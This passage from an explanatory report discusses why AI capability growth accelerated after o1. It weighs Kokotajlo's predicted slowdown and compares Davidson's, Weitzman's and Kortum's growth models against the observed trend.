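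The most plausible account combines these explanations. Researchers joined known methods into a component that made two further uses of compute worthwhile, and companies then put more compute into both. No published measurement separates how much each explanation contributed.

Based on his explanation, Kokotajlo predicted in December 2025 that growth would return towards its long-run average, perhaps starting "about now", because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace once it makes up most of their training compute. By September 2026 the index showed no such slowdown. Reinforcement learning may not yet have reached that share, or other improvements may have sustained the growth instead.

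Neither model predicted the acceleration. A fixed trend can't accelerate, and the stock model would have needed a surge in research effort that the available figures don't show. Davidson's model does speed up as investment rises and AI takes over research, but progress was still faster than he expected. The recombination view allows for surges after a useful component arrives, but nobody had used it to forecast the timing or size of a surge. The lack of a lull after o1 fits Weitzman's version better than the stock model or Kortum's search model. This is weak evidence, because compute for reinforcement learning and inference was also growing and could have hidden a lull.
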